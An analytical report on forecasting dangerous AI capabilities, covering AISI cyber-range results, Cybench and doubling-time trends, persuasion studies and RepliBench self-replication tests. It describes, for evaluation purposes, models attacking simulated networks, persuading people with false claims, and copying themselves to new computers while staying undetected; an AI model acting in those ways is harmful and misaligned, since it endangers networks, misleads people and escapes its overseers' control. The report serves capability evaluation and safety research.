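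No frontier model appears to have public hacking scores from a series of dated checkpoints. The closest thing is a set of results from two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a stronger one from April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the two because outsiders had confused their results. Two versions aren't enough to tell whether the ability rose steadily or jumped.

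### What would make a first success a forecast

By these standards, a first success becomes a forecast only when it comes with a lead time to a named event, an interval with a record of how often similar intervals have contained the true date, and a false-alarm rate measured on cases in which the event did not happen.

A forecast of this kind might be that, with 90% confidence, a model will complete a cyber range with automated protection four to ten months after the first completion of an unprotected one. The public record can't support those numbers because it contains only one such gap, the seven months between The Last Ones and Zero Energy, and nobody published a forecast of this form beforehand. AISI's estimate that open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months comes closer because it gives a lead time as an interval, but it doesn't include how often the actual lead time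 has fallen outside that interval.

A forecast also needs a deadline, because without one it can never be proved wrong. Howe has a similar problem with runs that stopped before acquiring an ability they might have gained with more training, and separates these from runs that could never have acquired it.

Testers can't block AI progress to create a comparison case, but they could make a weaker substitute from old results. AISI could use the earlier first successes on its short tasks to estimate how long models usually took to solve the next difficulty level, then test that estimate on the later ones. Levels still unsolved by the predicted deadline would serve as negative cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10% would take 29 negative cases with no false alarms, and more if strong new models tend to solve several tasks at once.

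## First completions on cybersecurity challenges, 2024 to 2026

AISI's short hacking tasks provide the longest public record of how quickly models move from a first success to reliable success, and from one difficulty level to the next. According to AISI, models started completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023. They succeeded at that level just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and half the time by late 2025.

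Progress at expert level was faster. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in AISI's first tests of it. The Decoder reported a later AISI figure of 68.6% for the same model. GPT-5.5 scored slightly above that later figure, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about half the time.

Models took about two years to go from a first success to 50% on apprentice-level tasks, but only about a year to go from no successes to roughly 70% on expert-level tasks. Progress probably sped up, but the comparison is rough because AISI's description of apprentice tasks changed. In 2025 AISI described them as needing less than a year of experience, and in July 2026 as needing one to three years. If AISI also moved tasks between levels, the percentages from the two periods aren't quite comparable.

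The spread of difficulty within a level also matters. The first success at expert level comes on whichever expert task is easiest for models, while the average covers all of them. If a level had one easy task and seven very hard ones, models would solve the easy one early and take much longer to solve the others, even if they improved at a constant pace.

Models may become reliable soon after they can solve half the tasks at a given level. The Decoder reported that every leading model had fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. If those include the apprentice level, models went from solving half the apprentice tasks to solving all of them within a few months, after taking two years to reach half. AISI was raising its token limits at about that time, which may have contributed.

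Mythos Preview was also more reliable on AISI's longest tasks than on its expert tasks. AISI found that it completed all six tasks that take a person eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. It failed almost a third of its attempts at expert level. The two results may come from different checkpoints. Even so, the date a forecaster gives for when models became reliable on "the hardest tasks" will depend on whether hard means long or specialised.

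### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

Cybench's 40 competition tasks went from mostly unsolved to all solved in under two years. In the original 2024 tests, models working without hints solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. That limit rose to 132 minutes in the 2025 tests and to almost 25 hours by April 2026.

The earlier cap of 15 rounds of action probably exaggerated the final jump, and solutions published online may have too. These three sets of results don't show when a model first solved the 25-hour task, so we can't work out from them how long models then took to solve it reliably.

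RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concluded that CTFs may be approaching saturation, and that ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems could soon follow. It recommended tests with active defenders.

### How far models got on The Last Ones before one finished

The Last Ones gives more detail because AISI counts the steps each attempt completes. The simulated network has four separate sections, and AISI built in weaknesses that form the 32-step route from a first foothold to control of the whole network.

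*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 to about 16 steps, the average AISI later reported for it.

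The first completion of all 32 steps came in April 2026, two months after the release of Opus 4.6. A straight line through the two averages at 10 million tokens rises by 0.45 steps a month and doesn't reach 32 until early 2030. That date is too late partly because Mythos Preview had ten times as many tokens, and partly because a first success depends on the best attempt instead of the average one, and the best attempt in the study had already reached 22 steps.

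That attempt completed 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated that the 22 completed steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range (its later estimate for the range is about 20 hours). On the 14-hour estimate, the completed steps average about 16 minutes each and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. A forecaster who measured progress in expert hours would have expected the first completion later still.

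Early progress can also poorly predict where a model will stop. AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, but then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The two problems might take different amounts of time to fix.

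The record covers a year and a half of models, but outsiders relying on AISI's study had at most two months' notice of the first completion. The study includes Opus 4.6, so it can't have appeared before February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI itself may have seen the trend earlier, depending on when it tested the older models.

### After the first completion

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts, six more than Opus 4.6. Its three completed attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven that failed averaged about 18. Those seven are its worst attempts, so comparing them with all of Opus 4.6's slightly understates Mythos Preview's performance. But they suggest that it usually stalled around the middle, as Opus 4.6 did, and could often finish once it got past that point.

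Much of the rise in the average from 16 to 22 came from the completions, so forecasters could not have used that part of the rise to predict them.

GPT-5.5 also completed the range within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) covered the next set of results, which AISI published on 13 May. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, five weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

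Progress then appears to have slowed. In the joint study by AISI and CAISI that summer, the two best closed models finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its time horizons. By that standard, no model had clearly achieved reliable success three to four months after the first completion. But ten attempts are too few to rule it out, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed seven times or fewer in about a third of such tests.

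### Cooling Tower

The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer network that runs physical equipment.

Partial progress was a weaker predictor of the first completion here than on The Last Ones. In AISI's study of models released up to February 2026, the most recent ones averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third. GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either, according to the personal blog monkfrom.earth. In the spring, these scores gave forecasters little reason to expect a completion by May.

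The scoring may be partly responsible. With only seven steps, each probably covers more work, so a model can improve a lot without gaining a point. Results from the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview might have shown whether models made steady progress between three steps and seven, but AISI's May post describes the range only as "previously unsolved".

### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, to last. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, Constantin reported. The range has no planted route and tests whether models can find a way through a network after its designers have analysed the likely threats and reviewed its security, according to the summary of AISI's technical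 report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. An unrelated fault in AISI's equipment ended one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs early. Even if that run counts as a failure, 11 successes out of 12 would rule out a true success rate below about 62%.

Perfect scores can hide further progress, but the two Astra models still differed in the time and cost of their successful runs. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, far below either median. Thesis9 pointed out that some news reports, by contrasting that run with the five months spent building the range, compared breaking into a network with building one. A useful comparison would be with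 the time human attackers take on the same range.

Both Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools. This may help explain why success on The Last Ones didn't carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on that range in AISI's summer tests, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But the skills that let a model follow a planted route may not be enough to find an unplanned one.

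### What the test conditions change

AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to its models at release, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could achieve. Testing without safeguards helps date the underlying ability, because a refusal would have looked like a failure. Safeguards can't explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, since AISI tested all three without them.

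The configuration error that improved the models' starting position is a bigger problem for forecasters. The models still had no login details, but they effectively started with an attacker's foothold, much as models do on AISI's earlier ranges. If getting in from outside was meant to be the least certain stage, the error removed the stage most likely to produce a mix of successes and failures. Without the error, GPT-6 Astra might have succeeded in only some of its runs, and the first success might have come months before reliable success.

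Zero Energy also had no security staff. A defender who noticed an attack after ten hours would have stopped most of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours, and probably a larger share of GPT-6 Astra's. With active defenders on the range, the two models could therefore have differed in success rate as well as speed.

Other conditions could have made the test harder or easier. The small network had no cloud systems, which gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than the range required.

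### Was the change on Zero Energy really sudden?

The best evidence would be how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed attempts. Thesis9 doesn't measure this, but it reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been fairly close to success, which would make the change less abrupt than the scores imply.

Partial progress is also harder to define on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no fixed list of steps, and attempts may take different paths. AISI could still count something common to every path, such as how many machines a model controls by the end, but a model may control many machines without getting closer to the one it needs.

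Tests of separate skills gave mixed signals. On Irregular's single-skill challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time in simulated network attacks and 85% of the time in finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both, but the two models were almost equal at avoiding detection, at 51% and 52%. The differences in the first two skills could be decisive over a long chain of steps, even though they look small. If an attack needed 32 independent successes in a row, a model with a 94% success rate per step would complete it 14% of the time, and one with an 85% rate would complete it less than 1% of the time.

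Gradual improvement could also have produced the perfect scores. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate on Zero Energy was 20%, it would still have had a 7% chance of failing 12 attempts in a row. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview went from 30% to 60% between two checkpoints. Three gains of that size would take a model from 20% to 51%, 75% and then 88%, under the earlier assumption of equal, independent steps. At 88%, it would have about a one in four chance of succeeding in all 11 attempts.

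That calculation rests on very small counts. The gains would also have had to come quickly, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. But AISI tested no checkpoints between the two models, so its results would have been the same whether the ability had grown over several weeks or appeared all at once.

### The intervals between first successes

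The table lists the first successes in order. The last column gives the time until the first success on a harder test, but the tests differed in kind as well as difficulty.

| Test | First success | Later result | Time between them | Time to a harder first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's apprentice tasks | 2023 | 50% on average, late 2025 | about two years | about two years, to expert tasks |
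| AISI's expert tasks | April 2025 | 73% on average, April 2026 | about a year | about a year, to The Last Ones |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 (3 of 10) | 7 of 10, summer 2026 | three to four months | five weeks, to Cooling Tower; seven months, to Zero Energy |
| Zero Energy | November 2026 (every completed run) | already reliable | none | not yet known |

Both kinds of interval have become shorter, which is consistent with faster progress. But there are too few results to conclude that the next range will be solved within a few months, or that the first model to solve it will succeed on every attempt. AISI chose how far apart in difficulty to place its tests, so a shorter interval may only reflect a smaller increase in difficulty. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the intervals can't be adjusted for this.

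The seven months before the first success on Zero Energy include the five months it took to build the range. AISI built its harder ranges after the April completion of The Last Ones, so Zero Energy could not have been ready before September even if work on it began immediately. OpenAI's announcement about Astra came at the start of that month, so a model able to solve Zero Energy may have existed before the test was finished. In that case, the true interval was less than five months, and the rest of the seven months was a delay in measurement.

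The same delay could explain why reliable success came immediately. AISI had already tested a series of weaker models on The Last Ones and was still testing when a model first finished it. The earliest version of Astra that could finish even one in ten runs of Zero Energy may have existed only during training, before AISI had the range ready. AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy. If any of them complete only some of their runs, the results will help show whether models progress gradually from failing every run to completing every run.

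AISI's next version of the range will also test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol from both would show whether it fails to break in or to get further once inside.

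## How published forecasts of cyber capability turned out

Few intervals between first successes are on record, so forecasters of hacking ability have mostly used other data. Some extend a trend in the length of task that models can complete. Others predict a benchmark score from a model's release date, or ask people for estimates. Enough of these forecasts have come due to be scored, and most of those about hacking predicted slower progress than occurred.

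### Doubling times and their revisions

Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time on its short hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7. The later estimate is based on the trend since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The revision roughly doubled the expected yearly growth, from 2.8 times to 5.9 times.

Other groups also found faster growth in recent years than over the longer record. Lyptus Research estimated doubling times of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024, both from the same set of results (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). For METR's software tasks, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023.

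| Trend | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, models from 2019 to mid-2025 | hacking | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
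| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | software | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | software | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |

A forecaster has to choose between a long record, which includes many models from a slower period, and a short one with few models. The two newest models in Lyptus's data, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above the trend lines for both the long and the short record.

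AISI tested how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend. The test measured how much each existing model affected the fit, so it couldn't show whether later models would follow the trend.

The same problem affects the uncertainty bands around METR's trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends that trend to predict when models will handle a week or a year of work, warns that its bands cover variation between models but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. It also follows a METR rule that leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, so a trend fitted this way would not show a sudden improvement in the strongest models.

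AISI describes its trend curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It made the February estimate internally and reported it in May, together with the two results that exceeded it. Comparing the estimate with those results is still a fair test of the method, because people who plan around a doubling time are using it as a forecast.

### A check on AISI's trend

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months later. By then, the horizon would have reached about 28 minutes if it had doubled every eight months, or about 41 minutes if it had doubled every 4.7 months. With the same token budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

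Its 80% horizon could have been shorter than eight hours, because AISI calculates the horizon from a curve fitted to the whole suite, and failures on shorter tasks bring it down. In AISI's study of token budgets, the best models had a horizon of about two hours under the 2.5-million-token cap. If that figure applies to the models of April 2026, the horizon had been doubling about every two months since Sonnet 4.5, and the faster of the two forecasts was too low by a factor of three.

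Sonnet 4.5 may also be above or below the trend line, because AISI fits the line to several models. If the line had been at 32 minutes in September, twice Sonnet 4.5's figure, the faster trend would have given about 80 minutes in April. To reach eight hours by April, the line would have had to be at more than three hours in September.

The direction of the error is clearer than its size. The newest models succeed almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, so AISI's upper error bars for them are very large.

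The trend on METR's software tasks held up much better. Adding Mythos Preview shortened AISI's estimate of the doubling time on those tasks only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4, so a forecaster who had extended that trend would have had little to revise in April. Either Mythos Preview improved more at hacking than at programming in general, or AISI's six long tasks happened to suit it.

### From six minutes to three hours

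Peters found a six-minute horizon for the best models of June 2025, and Lyptus found a three-hour horizon for the best models of February 2026. This is the largest apparent jump in the record. If all of it were growth, the horizon would have doubled every 1.6 months, more than three times as fast as in Lyptus's own recent trend.

Lyptus's trend can be used to estimate roughly how much of the difference comes from progress and how much from measurement. Projecting back eight months from 3.1 hours, at one doubling every 5.7 months, gives a horizon of about 70 minutes in June 2025, nearly 12 times what Peters measured for the same period. The true ratio is probably somewhat smaller, since Lyptus's newest models were above its trend line, but measurement still appears to account for more of the difference than progress does.

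The estimates of human solve times are a likely reason Peters's horizon was so far below the one METR had found for software. Peters's AI-assisted estimates used first solve times from Cybench as their main reference points, and those reflect the pace of the fastest contest teams. Peters later agreed with a reader that this could be a significant reason for the gap. For the 2026 study, Lyptus had ten security professionals calibrate the times.

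Suppose an ordinary professional takes five times as long as the fastest contest team. Switching from contest times to professional times would then turn a six-minute horizon into a 30-minute one, even though no model had improved.

The test conditions changed too. Peters stopped each model after 15 or 25 tool calls, depending on the test, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens for its three-hour figure, according to The Decoder. For the new study, Peters and a colleague planned three to five attempts per task instead of one, which makes the horizon estimate less noisy but doesn't systematically raise it.

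The first study's results were quite noisy. The small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed mainly to chance. Peters left o4-mini out of the trend, so it rested on seven models. For two of these, GPT-2 and GPT-3, Peters assumed a score of zero on all the capture-the-flag tasks without testing them. That was a reasonable assumption, but it means the early part of the trend depends on very short command-line exercises.

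The starting level can affect a predicted date more than the doubling time does. Models would reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, in early 2029 on Peters's figures and in late 2027 on Lyptus's, even though Lyptus found a longer doubling time.

### From release dates to benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a more formal forecast in February. They compared six ways to predict the best score any model would achieve on a test by a given date. Two of these predict the score directly from either training computation or release date. The other four first use one of those inputs to predict a measure of general ability, then convert that into a score.

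One measure of general ability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. The other, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many tests. With Elo and release dates, the calculation has two steps:

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × rating + f)))

The team fitted c and d to the best models at each date, and e and f to all the models. The second formula produces an S-shaped curve, so scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near 100%.

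To choose between the six methods, the researchers tested them on past results (backtesting). They ordered 38 models by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the best scores in the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over six general tests, in percentage points.

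| Route to the score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date and PC-1 gave the smallest error, but the researchers used release date and Elo because nearly every leading model has a public Elo rating. The backtest was also easier than their main forecasts, which looked 11 months ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months.

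They made two forecasts for each test. The low one assumed a single simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and two million tokens. The high one also used the best published results, which came from teams that had worked to get better performance from the models. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 55% and 66% on Cybench, and 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software.

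By the end of 2025 the best scores were 82% on Cybench and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The high forecast was 16 points too low for hacking and six points too high for programming. The low forecasts can't be scored against these results because they were for the simple scaffold.

The Cybench outcome is slightly uncertain. It is probably the score for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic reported as about 82% on a subset of the tasks, as Peters noted. The score on all 40 tasks could be different, though hardly by enough to make the forecast accurate.

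The Cybench forecast was at least half a year late. The researchers expected scores of 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December, so their curve would have passed 82% in about July 2026. Their 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Mythos Preview had a near-perfect score by 7 April 2026, so scores passed 90% at the very start of that interval or before it.

Pimpale and colleagues had identified a likely reason in advance. Their high and low forecasts differed by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 11 on Cybench. They thought the gap on Cybench was smaller because few people had yet tried to get good scores out of existing models. A trend fitted to those scores could not include later gains from better scaffolds. They also warned that nearly all their data came from models trained before the shift to long written reasoning, and that progress might be faster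 than they predicted.

### What people expected

A survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the best Cybench score at the end of 2025. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Of the 421 respondents, 345 answered the Cybench question, and their median forecast was close to the statistical forecast.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues, high forecast | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
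|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |

The survey covered five tests of AI ability. Its median forecasts were almost exactly right on machine-learning research and advanced mathematics, and 13 points too low on computer use. Of the four tests scored in percentages, Cybench had the least accurate forecast. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not sceptics about AI.

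Part of the error came from the survey itself, which listed 35% as the best Cybench score so far. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they had not known about a US government test in which OpenAI's o1 scored 45%. The median respondent expected the odds of success to triple from the survey's figure. Tripling the odds from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, so the outdated figure could explain nearly half of the 20-point miss.

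Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave and suggested two other explanations for the forecasting errors. Some respondents had focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. This second mistake was about what companies would disclose rather than what models could do. It would distort a forecast of first successes in the same way, because no one can count a first success until it is reported.

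Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained the result, compared with 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests some overconfidence about hacking, but the evidence is weaker than 130 ranges would normally provide, because they all concerned the same event and a single surprising model could have made many of them wrong at once.

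A few forecasters did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff, who finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, did particularly well on Cybench. But all three got their worst results by overestimating progress, one on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on the machine-learning test. Their success on Cybench may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid progress more than insight into hacking.

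The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* The last estimate, from nine forecasters, was 82.6%, almost exactly right. It has no date, so the forecasters may have made it after seeing the result.

The survey's respondents also gave a median probability of 60% that OpenAI would raise its hacking risk rating from low to medium by the end of 2025. OpenAI did so within a few months, with its research agent Deep Research. Most respondents had correctly thought this more likely than not, but one outcome isn't enough to judge whether 60% was a good estimate.

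### First successes compared with averages

No published study appears to have compared forecasts based on first successes with forecasts based on average scores or general ability. Forecasts based on averages have included numbers that can be checked against results, while those based on first successes have mostly been informal. For example, AISI expected its Zero Energy range to remain unsolved for much longer than it did, but AISI gave no date, so the size of the error can't be measured.

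Epoch AI has the broadest record of averages. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and plotted the leading models against a straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI's tests are only a few of those in the index, so AISI's choice of tasks can't fully explain why Mythos Preview beat its trend. A forecaster who had extended the index's trend would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview in about November 2026 instead of April.

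An index of averages can also leave out a first success. Epoch AI couldn't include Mythos Preview's first completion of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the model's average progress on that range. Saturation also hid a gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Both scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder ones.

The statistical forecast, the survey and the two trends all underestimated the speed of progress. These errors are not independent evidence that such methods always underestimate it, because they all depend on a handful of models released between late 2025 and April 2026. If progress slowed down, the same methods would predict successes too early.

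Averages also seem to predict other averages better than they predict a single event, such as a first success on an individual task. Pimpale and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who could predict models' overall performance on a large collection of tests but not their performance on individual tasks.

In principle, a forecaster can convert a trend in time horizons into a date for a first success. A model given ten attempts at a task has an even chance of at least one success when its success rate on each attempt is about 7%. The task length at which its success rate drops to that level depends on the slope of its success curve, which is how quickly the rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, like Sonnet 4.5, that length is about 15 hours if the slope is 1 and two hours if the slope is 2.

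The Last Ones is a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months and the slope (how sharply reliability falls as tasks get longer) was 1, the best model would have had an even chance of a first completion by about the end of November 2025. With a slope of 2, that date moves to January 2027. A model first completed the task in April 2026, between the two dates. The calculation is only illustrative, because a cyber range differs from a short task and AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on it. But it shows that a doubling time alone leaves more than a year of uncertainty about a first success, and AISI reports that its tasks are too short to measure the slope for its newest models.

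## Persuasion, self-replication and leaving the test environment

Forecasting when a model will first complete a task requires a task with an end point, which persuasion tests lack. Researchers typically have a model argue with people about a political statement, then measure by how many percentage points their attitudes differ from those of a control group. Even a weak model will shift opinion a little, so someone has to decide how many points count as a first success.

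### Choosing a bar for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive short messages. They had 24 models of widely different sizes write 720 messages on 10 American political issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models ten or more times smaller. After the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero. The best models' messages were already almost always coherent and on topic, so making models larger seemed unlikely to make them much more persuasive.

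In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations instead of single messages, in three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 percentage points of attitude change (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). AISI, which helped run the research, reports that persuasiveness rose with scale in both commercial and open models. The team gave the open models identical conversational training so that differences in training method could not distort the comparison.

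With a slope this gradual, the forecast depends largely on where the bar is set. If the best current model moves opinion by 9 points, a developer would need about 4 times as much computation to reach a bar of 10 points, but about 77 times as much to reach 12. Across the slope's 95% interval, the computation needed to reach 12 points ranges from about 26 to about 640 times the current amount.

Measurement error can also make the first recorded success come earlier. If ten models each have a true effect of 9 points, and the standard error of each measurement is 1 point, there is an 82% chance that at least one will appear to pass the 10-point bar. Testing more models therefore raises the chance of recording a success, just as repeating attempts at a hacking task does.

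In the conversation study, persuasiveness came more from post-training and prompting than from model size. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In one version, the model learned from examples of persuasive conversations. In another, a second model predicted which of several possible replies would persuade best, and the first model sent that one. Prompting, which means changing the model's written instructions, raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and the most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. A 51% gain would take the 9-point model in the example to 13.6 points, past both bars, with no increase in size. A 27% gain would take it to 11.4 points, past only the lower bar.

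The message study correctly predicted that growth in size alone would bring modest gains, since ten times the computation added only 1.6 points. But a forecaster who relied on size would have missed much larger changes from other causes. In the conversation study, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were presumably the same size. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get that gain from scale. AISI also found that small open models with special training in persuasion could rival much larger ones, so the date on which a large model reaches a given threshold is a poor guide to when a small one will.

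A test could require accuracy as well as persuasion, which might change which model passes first. AISI reports that telling models to use many facts made their claims substantially less accurate, with the largest drops in two of the most persuasive models. A tester who measures only attitude change would record a success for a model that persuades people with false claims. That may suit someone worried about propaganda, but not someone who wants to know when models can explain a policy well.

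Human performance is a less arbitrary benchmark. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues ran an online quiz with 1,242 participants. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success, tried to steer each quiz-taker towards an assigned answer. Quiz-takers chose that answer about 68% of the time with the model and 60% with a human. The model's advantage was about 10 percentage points when the assigned answer was wrong and about 3 when it was right.

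The model clearly met the stated bar, but the date of this result is a poor basis for a forecast. The model passed the first time the researchers tried the comparison, so an earlier model might have passed too. The human persuaders were ordinary online participants, and professional campaigners or salespeople might have beaten the model. The test was also a quiz, where most people have no stake in the answer, so it doesn't show that the same model would win an argument about immigration.

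### Self-replication in parts

Self-replication has a clearer end point than persuasion, because a copy of the model either runs on another computer or does not. But testers can't safely let a model attempt the whole task on the open internet, so they test parts of it. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, has 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering four areas: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's own parameters, copying them onto new computers, and keeping the copy running.

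The researchers tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had ten attempts at each task and passed if any of them succeeded. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on nine of the 20 when tested on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

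AISI later tracked results on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

| Part of the task | Results for the five best models, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power and money | strongest |
| Copying the model onto new computers | weaker |
| Keeping access to those computers | weaker |

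A rise in the average success rate from 5% to 60% can overstate progress towards self-replication, because the average doesn't show which parts models fail on. If four parts had a success rate of 60% each and were independent, a model would complete all four in 13% of attempts. If two had rates of 95% and the other two 25%, the average would still be 60%, but the model would complete all four in only 6% of attempts. Improvements in the early parts could raise the average for years without bringing a complete success much closer.

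Allowing ten attempts at each part widens this gap. A model that succeeds at each of four parts one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once on a given part, but would get through all four in a row only once in 10,000 attempts. First successes on different parts may also come from different models, so a chart of the earliest date for each part could be complete before any single model could do all four.

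Completing the whole task involves work that tests of the separate parts leave out. A tester normally starts each part from a clean, correct state, but a model attempting the whole task has to build on its own earlier work, including mistakes it hasn't noticed. AISI notes that a model would also have to stay undetected throughout a real attempt, and that its test tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. For these reasons, AISI judged in late 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions. It had also seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without instructions.

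A model that fails one part of a task may still complete the whole task. For example, a model that can't buy computing power doesn't need to if someone has already given it some. Several models working together may also complete a task that none of them can do alone, and tests of a single model would not show this.

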